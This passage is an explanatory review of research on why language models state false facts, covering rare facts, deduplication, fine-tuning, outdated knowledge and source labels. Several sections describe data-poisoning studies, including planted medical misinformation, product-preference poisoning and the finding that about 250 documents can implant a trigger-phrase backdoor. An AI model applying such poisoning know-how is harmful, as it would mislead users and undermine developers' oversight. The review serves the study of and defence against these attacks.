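### Missing from the corpus, or present but not learned

A model may get a rare fact wrong because the corpus does not contain it, in which case the developer has to find a source that does. If the fact is in the corpus but the model has not learned it, the developer needs to make it appear more often or train a larger model.

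It is difficult to tell from a model's answers alone whether a fact was missing from its training data. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched the training data of Pythia, a fully open model, for the answers to trivia questions. An earlier method had treated a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model got it right every time. Of the questions this method would label unanswerable, 94.7% had an answer in the corpus, the same share as in the whole test set (10,672 of 11,266 questions). An inconsistent answer was therefore practically no evidence that the data was missing. These figures are approximate, because a language model judged whether each document contained the answer, and people agreed with it 82.8% of the time.

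The Russian search company Yandex investigated the same problem while developing a model for its Alice assistant. The team first compared a smaller model that could search the web with a larger one that could not (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). The smaller model did much better on short factual questions, and the documents it retrieved supported its correct answers, so the information was available online.

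The team then collected pages that helped answer the test questions, confirmed that training on them raised factual scores, and looked for them in its own corpus. Only 35% of the pages were in the final version. The company's filters had removed another 24% from the raw data, and the remaining 41% had never been in it. The team did not reuse these pages when it built the new corpus, to avoid selecting data to suit the test.

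It then doubled the size of the raw corpus and improved the filters to keep more factual pages. The new data mixture raised the score on HardMultiQA, a demanding Russian test of factual knowledge, from 51.2% to 56.1%, with the same architecture and 2 trillion training tokens in each case. The mixture also included rewritten pages and new material on mathematics and programming, so the added factual pages are not the only possible cause.

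The finished model scored 67.9%, compared with 65.9% for the company's previous model, which had about three times as many parameters. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated, by extrapolating from BLOOM, that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare facts. Improving the data seems to take far fewer resources than adding parameters, at least for the subjects a developer chooses to cover. On an English trivia test, the older model still scored higher, at 84.0% to 79.0%.

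### How common associations crowd out rare facts

A model may also give a common answer where a rare one is correct. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, imagine a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model that ignored the brand could give "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 and "blue" the rest. Its average penalty for the colour would be only about 0.008. Learning that Brand B is different could lower the penalty by no more than that, so pre-training rewards the model very little for learning it.

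The correct answer may still be among the model's predictions. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among one model's 50 most likely answers.

Liu and colleagues propose PretrainRL, a method that lowers the probability of the common wrong answers while raising that of the right one. For each type of question, they listed the 20 answers the model tended to give most often. They paired the right answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from this list, and trained the model to prefer the right one. This technique, direct preference optimisation, is normally used in post-training, but they applied it to base models and combined it with ordinary next-token training on the right answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects.

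| Model | Before | Next-token training only | Preference training only | PretrainRL (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 30.0 | 9.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 38.5 | 13.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 50.2 |

For the two Qwen models, further next-token training on the same facts would have produced about 70% of the gain. Preference training alone reduced accuracy, but in combination it added 8 to 10 points. Training used the PopQA questions themselves, about three times each, so the results show that the method can teach a chosen set of facts, but not that it corrects errors about other rare facts.

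It also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8 to 66.1, and its score on school mathematics from 83.6 to 81.0, although its score on harder mathematics improved. Liu and colleagues say there was no noticeable overall decline, which seems to understate the loss of nearly six points on reasoning.

Common associations can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it can recall the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity cannot be Einstein, but the words "special relativity" may still lead a model to choose him over Enrico Fermi. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In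 many cases the model got the necessary facts right when asked about them separately, so more documents about the two scientists would probably not have helped. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often the associations occur in training data, but they inferred this from the models' answers rather than counting occurrences in the corpora.

### Repetition, deduplication and rewriting

Developers have good reasons to remove duplicates. Training on forty copies of a page takes about forty times as much computing as training on one. A model is also more likely to reproduce a text word for word if the text appears often in the training data, which is a problem if it is private or under copyright. But repetition also helps a model learn rare facts. Hron and colleagues think it probably reduces hallucination in ordinary models, but warn that too much may be harmful.

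In the imaginary example from earlier, forty health sites had copied the text of a hospital page. If deduplication leaves one version, the model trains on that statement of the dose once in each pass instead of forty times. This matters little for a common drug, because many other pages give its dose in their own words. For a rarely used drug, the copies may be the only repetition of its dose. Deduplication compares texts, not facts, so it probably does the most harm when a fact appears in only one wording.

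The size of this loss is uncertain. Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents for some questions, and Hron and colleagues repeated a whole dataset, but neither group removed only the extra copies and then measured which facts the model forgot. Facts that appear once also have some value. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that models made more correct new predictions in materials science and genomics when more of their training facts appeared only once.

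Rewriting documents in several forms partly helps, because it repeats the fact without repeating the text. In Yandex's example, a language model can turn a sentence saying that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 into a tour guide's speech, an entry in an old chronicle, or a question and answer. Yandex tested this on encyclopedia pages that it knew contained the answers to a factual test.

| Training material | Score, % |
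|---|---|
| Original texts, repeated | 59.5 |
| Questions and answers | 59.6 |
| Rewrites | 61.8 |
| Repeated texts and questions | 62.7 |
| Repeated texts and rewrites | 64.1 |
| All three | 66.4 |

In short training runs, rewrites worked better than exact copies, but the best mixture included both. When the team used rewritten pages in a longer run with a much larger corpus, the expected gain did not appear, and scores were sometimes lower than in the shorter runs. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text. More passes through the data did not solve the problem.

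The team then extended the rewriting to about 30% of its factual web pages. Together with the other improvements to the corpus, this raised the HardMultiQA score by about 5 points in a long run. A developer who adds a lot of good text may therefore need to repeat or rewrite the rare facts already in the corpus, or the model may learn them less well.

### Supplying documents when the model answers

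An organisation that uses someone else's model usually can't change its pre-training, but it can give the model documents to read. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, accuracy on rare facts was no longer low. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts.

Gu and colleagues gave their models passages from the models' training data. One 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 22.6% of the Google questions correctly from memory and 49.2% with a passage containing the answer. On the Wikipedia questions, its accuracy rose from 16.9% to 55.1%. Since the passages were already in the training data, much of the difficulty must have been in learning or recalling the facts.

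Supplying a passage weakened but did not remove the link between frequency and accuracy. When Gu and colleagues gave the same model the original Wikipedia passages, it answered 74.0% of questions correctly if its training data also contained the answer, and 68.0% if it did not. Training on a fact may help a model answer questions about a passage containing it, although the questions whose answers were missing from the training data could also have been harder.

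Irrelevant passages reduce the benefit. On the Google questions, adding one irrelevant passage after the useful one lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. The model did worse with only an irrelevant passage than with no passage at all. Yandex found a similar weakness in a model it had trained on long documents and questions about them. Documents without the answer cut the model's factual scores by 30–40%, because it had learned to rely too heavily on the text it was given. Including irrelevant documents in the training examples reduced the loss to 10%.

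### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Organisations also try to add their own facts to a model by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This can make the model less accurate on facts from its earlier training.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

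The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · *k* − 8.3 · *u*

Here *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the fine-tuning set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. The damage came mainly from long training. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts. On test questions it had reliably answered before, the model was still right 95.6% of the time if they stopped at the best point, after about 5 to 10 passes, but only 55.8% of the time after 50 passes. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts largely prevents the problem, but neither helps an organisation much if it wants the model to learn those facts.

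Later studies found the same effect in long answers and in the individual claims of instruction data, according to *Stick to What You Know* (2026). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer models and compared ways to prevent it (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

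| Method | Earlier facts still correct, % | New facts learned, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78 | 95 |
| Known facts only | 96 | – |
| Changing only the attention layers | 93 | 1 |
| Self-distillation | 91 | about 93–95 |

When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and froze the rest of the network, the model learned the format of the task but almost none of the new facts. They also tried self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy, then trained it on the new facts with a penalty whenever its predictions moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning and lost far fewer old ones.

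Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why the model forgets. The evidence favoured interference between similar names over two other explanations, that the model runs out of capacity or that it learns to answer whether or not it knows. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes instead of realistic names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

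The damage was smaller with more typical fine-tuning data. After training on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts fell 2.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning but rose 3.1 points with self-distillation. An organisation that only wants to change the model's format or tone can use examples whose facts the model already knows. If it wants to add its own product names or customer records, retrieval avoids this kind of forgetting because it leaves the parameters unchanged. If the organisation fine-tunes anyway, it should then test the model on older facts about similar names, where interference is most likely.

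## False statements in the data, accidental and planted

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has learned its training data well. If a corpus repeats a false statement often enough, a model that predicts the corpus accurately will also predict the false statement. Some false statements are honest mistakes and others come from people who want to deceive, but a model learns both the same way during pre-training.

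### Why better prediction can mean more mistakes

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 80 of them wrongly say that it does. A model that gives the false version a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of about 0.50, compared with about 1.86 if it gave a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.8. If the model then always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat the myth every time, even though a fifth of the sentences contradict it.

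Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans looked for this effect in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects that many people are mistaken about, such as health, law and superstition. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and people answered 94% truthfully. Within most families of models, the larger ones were less truthful. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions in a similar form, which suggests that they had learned common misconceptions as well as facts.

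Two features of the test made large models look worse. Lin and colleagues had picked some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and they counted uninformative answers as truthful, which helped small models that tended to give such answers.

Post-training has since changed the result. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human examples and ratings, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that most of GPT-4's improvement came from post-training. This is possible because a large corpus usually contains both the myth and its correction. A base model may continue a chatty forum post with the myth and a medical reference page with the correction, and post-training can teach it to answer more like the reference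 page. If the corpus contained only the myth, post-training would have no correct version to draw on.

Some of the corpus's effect survives post-training. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared the medical claims of several post-trained models with the documents in their pre-training corpora. When asked directly about the evidence for unsupported claims, the models denied the claims in 85% of responses and supported them in 10%. All the models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines. But when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", two older models, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations.

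Models with open corpora seemed more likely to repeat a false claim when a larger share of the documents discussing the claim supported it. In OLMo and Alpaca, this share correlated more strongly with the models' answers than the number of supporting documents did. That fits the knuckle example, in which the balance between true and false sentences determines the prediction. But this is only a correlation, and claims that are popular online may differ from unpopular ones in other ways.

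### Planting medical misinformation

To show that false text causes false answers, researchers have to add it to a corpus and train a model on the result. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, did this with The Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. Text on these 60 topics made up about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile. The researchers had a language model write false articles on 10 of the topics in each field and used the other 10 for comparison.

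They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, as the article's supplement describes. One learned from the original corpus. For each of the other six, false articles on one of the fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment on vaccines, Alber and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and reduced the share of false text in steps to 0.001%.

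To measure harm, the researchers gave the models short openings, such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks", and manually reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages. Some of the vaccine openings, such as "dangers", invited negative claims, but the researchers gave the same openings to the models trained on clean data.

At doses of 0.5% and 1%, the models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. At the lowest dose, 0.001% (one million tokens, or about 2,000 articles), harmful content about vaccines rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information, which may be the total rate rather than the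 increase.

The evidence for the lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, in a summary for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038, which means a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the false articles had no effect. The evidence also comes from one corpus and small models without post-training.

### Why medical exams missed the damage

The altered models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These tests are mostly multiple-choice, and the researchers recorded which option each model gave the highest probability, so the models did not have to write any advice. Exam questions also cover all of medicine, and few would have involved the targeted topics. Models this small probably get many exam questions wrong anyway, so their scores had little room to fall.

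Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on models that had learned from false articles. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. According to the supplement, the models had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents, so the first two remedies might work better with a modern chatbot.

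The researchers had more success checking the models' output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two terms and the relation between them. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements of the same form, such as "this drug may treat this disease". A program then looked for the closest terms and relations in a graph of 416,302 medical facts and flagged statements that the graph did not contain. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

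These figures look less promising for everyday use. The method's overall accuracy of 78.1% implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the method flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 5 in 100 of a chatbot's answers were harmful, a method with the same error rates would flag about 58 of them, and fewer than 5 of those would be harmful. Many false alarms are likely because the method treats a true statement as false if it is missing from the graph.

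### How much false text changes an answer

The 0.001% figure is a share of the whole corpus. Only a small part of The Pile is about vaccines, so the false articles made up a much larger share of the training text about vaccines. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the share of false text on a subject. They further pre-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about well-established facts, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal. Each fact appeared in many styles and wordings, some with the right answer and some with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille or the tiger.

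| False share of the added text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

With equal amounts of true and false text, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time in most cases, presumably because their original training favoured the true one. Between 25% and 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and this proportion hardly changed with the amount of false text. The false text therefore mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not make the models noticeably less certain.

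Models often preferred the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switched suddenly to the false one. When all of the added text was false, the shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, so knowing a fact well does not necessarily protect a model from the effects of later training on false text.

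Churina and colleagues also found that the change occurred mainly in the later layers, the last stages of processing before the model produces a word. When they replaced an altered model's internal state at one point with that of a clean model, up to 56.8% of the false preferences reversed. Some of the information needed for the right answer must therefore have survived in the rest of the network.

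The added text covered only the tested facts, whereas the new data in an ordinary model update would cover millions of subjects, and the false share would differ between them. For a subject on which nearly all the new text is false, such as a rumour that reputable sources have ignored, the results at 90–100% may be more relevant.

### What survives post-training

Unlike these two studies, which used small models, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) followed planted falsehoods through the full process that turns a new base model into a chatbot. The researchers pre-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on a corpus in which 0.1% of the text favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The preferences were still measurable after post-training on clean data, and one finished model still wrongly replied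 that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

But a measurable effect can be small. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to pairs of statements that were identical except that the two names were swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models favoured the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did.

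| Parameters | 0.001% planted, base model | 0.001% planted, after post-training | 0.1% planted, base model | 0.1% planted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lower dose, the largest base model shifted nearly four times as much as the smallest. Post-training then removed most of the largest model's shift at both doses. A test of a base model, such as the one by Alber and colleagues, may therefore overstate the effect of planted text on people who use the finished chatbot. But preferences between companies may be easier to remove than false facts, and the largest model tested is far smaller than current commercial ones.

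### Right answers and wrong decisions

Most of these tests involve asking a model about the planted fact or comparing the probabilities of two answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined whether such tests predict what a model does when a decision depends on the fact. They further trained eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on matching text with the true capitals.

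The models then played a guessing game that was not in their training. Eight city names were on a board, and one was the capital of a given country. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and a simple program picked the city that best fitted the answers. The program could still pick the right city if any one answer was wrong. Since its rule never changed, any change in its picks had to come from the model's answers. The table gives percentages for four of the eight models.

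| Model | Prefers the false capital when tested directly | Game picks the false capital: true training | Game picks the false capital: false training | Game picks the right capital: true training | Game picks the right capital: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
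| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

After false training, the models favoured the false capital almost every time in the direct test, but the game seldom ended with that city. The program's error correction explains part of the difference. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time. It had learned to complete a sentence with the wrong city but did not consistently use that city in other kinds of question.

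The direct test could also miss damage. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still rated the true capital as more probable than the planted one in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the right city to the planted one. The false statements had brought the probabilities of the two capitals close together, but the direct test recorded only which was more probable. Most of Gemma's loss in accuracy came from picking cities other than the true and planted capitals, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a city that fits neither.

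Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a model by training it on the correct facts. In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the game picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that had never learned the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

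The corrected model could name the capital, but its yes-or-no answers to questions that depended on it had become almost random. The false capitals had not survived in some hidden form, since they were picked on only 25 of 825 boards. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, correction restored most of the ability, and 82.7% of picks were correct. Both results come from a single model with three runs of each experiment, and in two other models the extra training damaged the clean versions too. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often correction fails, but they are a reason to test a corrected model on the tasks it will perform.

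### A false story with the right number

The same study includes a real case from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on unrelated text, and asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

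The version trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for the version trained on the corrected posts and 1 for the version trained on the unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that correctly gave the number as 24 but called the cases "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that described the charges correctly led to no such claims, even when the number was inflated. A model can therefore learn a false claim from a corpus in which every figure is accurate, and fact-checking that focuses on figures will not catch the error.

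### The 250-document result

Planted text can also do a different kind of harm, by teaching a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise. In one of the best-known findings on this, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 250 planted documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team pre-trained these models on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Its members came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

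The effect was clear at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough to produce it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer. Someone reading a random sample of the corpus also couldn't expect to find a few hundred planted documents.

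The trigger result does not show that 250 documents could give a model the false belief that a vaccine is dangerous. Other documents did not discuss the trigger phrase, so nothing else in the corpus trained the model to respond to it differently. A model trained on a false claim about vaccines also trains on the true statements about them, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of those. This probably explains why false beliefs seem to depend on the share of supporting text, whereas a trigger depends on the number of documents.

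No experiment described here settles whether a fixed number of false documents would be enough to instill a belief, however large the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, and Graf and colleagues kept the share of planted documents the same as the corpus grew.

A trigger does nothing until someone uses it, and the gibberish it produces is easy to notice. But a model that has learned a false claim can mislead anyone who asks about the subject, and its answer may look reasonable.

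Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, though in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a harmful response to a trigger survived clean post-training when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus. At much lower doses, the response appeared on only about 1% of prompts, in a single run.

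### Propaganda written for models

Outside the laboratory, the Pravda network has caused the most concern. It is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to visit the sites, so the nonprofit suggested that the articles might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

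In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to articles on Pravda sites. Many news reports presented this as evidence that the network had corrupted the models' training data.

The links suggest that some of the false claims came from web search rather than training data. A chatbot that links to a recent article has usually found it by searching the web while answering, and would do so even if its training corpus contained nothing from the network. An answer without a link could come from either source. To separate them, a researcher could switch off web search and ask the same questions of models trained before and after the network began publishing on a large scale. NewsGuard tested the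 chatbots as people use them, so it measured the risk to users but could not show where the false claims came from.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the size of the effect later in 2025, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. The chatbots referred to these sites mostly when answering narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little sign of successful manipulation.

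The two tests measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had promoted and wrote some of its prompts to elicit false answers, so its rate should be higher than an ordinary user would see. The lower rate does not prove that training is unaffected, since search results can also supply a correction that the model would not have given from memory.

The laboratory experiments make it plausible that models learn the network's claims during training, particularly on subjects where the network has published far more than anyone else, but neither audit shows that this has happened. An organisation worried about this kind of propaganda can immediately limit which sites its chatbot may retrieve in searches, but only the developer can remove the articles from a training corpus.

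## Outdated, one-sided and machine-written sources

Some statements in a corpus were true when written but are now outdated, and others give only one of several accounts of an event. Training usually leaves out dates and sources, so a model has little information with which to identify these statements.

### Why knowledge can be older than the cutoff date

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date they stopped collecting training data. Much of what a model has learned may be years older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this with open models of the time. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best.

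RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

Most of the old versions came from web crawls. A 2023 crawl saves whatever is online that year, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Deduplication should remove many of these copies, but it missed some that differed only in spacing, as well as different versions of the same article. Models trained on The Pile closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, partly because The Pile includes that copy three times by design. A model trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile matched older text instead.

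The same could happen to the imaginary hospital page. If the hospital changed the dose in 2022, copies of the 2021 page on other sites might still outnumber the corrected page, and a model with a 2026 cutoff could give the old dose. Cheng and colleagues compared sources rather than subjects, and for *New York Times* articles the effective cutoff matched the end of the crawls. But subjects depend on different sources, so a model's knowledge is probably more current on some subjects than on others.

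*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a clinical guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Every model was less accurate on more recent guidelines, but accuracy declined gradually, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the corpus because other authors have had less time to cite them. A model can also sometimes work out the newer recommendation from the answer options, which would hide a sharp drop.

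Questions about news events show the end of a model's knowledge more clearly. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Its developer gives January 2025 as the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues think the earlier drop may mean that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that later updates were limited.

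However, their results table shows a drop within a week of the same date for four other models, from Moonshot, Mistral and Google. Four companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same week, so the questions or the text available online may have caused the drops. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer stated and the test supported.

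Even a model that has learned of a change may answer as if it had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models had learned of the reform. When asked about an old address without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding a date raised this share to as much as 100%.

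Where the date appeared also mattered in a smaller test on 80 addresses. When the date was in the system prompt (an operator's background instructions to the model) and reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When the date was in the question and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen did not examine the training data, but decades of text about the old provinces would explain the preference. More recent training data would not necessarily fix such an error, because these models already had the new information.

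### When sources disagree

Some sources contradict each other even though neither is out of date. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recall both accounts. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, choosing these because they contain many rarely repeated facts. They then used a language model to look for pairs of pages that disagreed about the same detail. The researchers kept a question about a disagreement only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it, which left 1,094 questions.

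None of the 32 models could search the web or see the pages. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions, only one on 45.3%, and neither or a wrong answer on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. On 206 questions, no model gave both accounts. Larger models gave more of the facts, but much of the improvement came from giving one account where smaller models gave none. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters gave exactly one account on 17.0% of questions, compared with 59.2% for the version with 397 billion.

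Pan and colleagues estimated how often each account appears in training data by counting the pages that support it in their collection of low-scoring web pages. They then compared the counts with the models' answers, using a regression that included both accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in pages supporting the rarer account was associated with a rise of 15.1 percentage points in complete answers. The same increase for the more common account was associated mainly with fewer failures and more one-sided answers.

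Pan and colleagues warn that these counts are only a proxy for what any particular model trained on. Most developers keep their corpora secret and may repeat or leave out different material, so the results are only associations. A model that gives only one account is not always at fault. One of their questions asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. Biographies generally say she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, so a model that gives only the 26th is probably right. The test measures how completely a model recalls what sources say, and a reader still has to judge which source is better.

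Models can partly judge how credible a claim is if they see where it comes from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information with a source attached to each version, and found that they ranked types of source by credibility in a consistent order. But repeating the claim from a less credible source could make the models favour it, and in ordinary pre-training, models see repeated claims without source labels.

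### Training with source labels

Most corpora already record each page's web address, so keeping it takes almost no extra work. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They used the text alone for the last 10% so that the model would also work without domain names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

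The labels also gave users some control over the output. Putting en.wikipedia.org before the model's text made toxic output less likely. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. The model can then learn what each group is like without being told which sources are good.

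*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar saving, with 60 billion tokens of text labelled with URLs matching 100 billion of ordinary text. Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training. Neither result shows that labels reduce hallucination, because the tests mostly measured general knowledge and reasoning. Gao and colleagues' model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary model, but each was trained only once.

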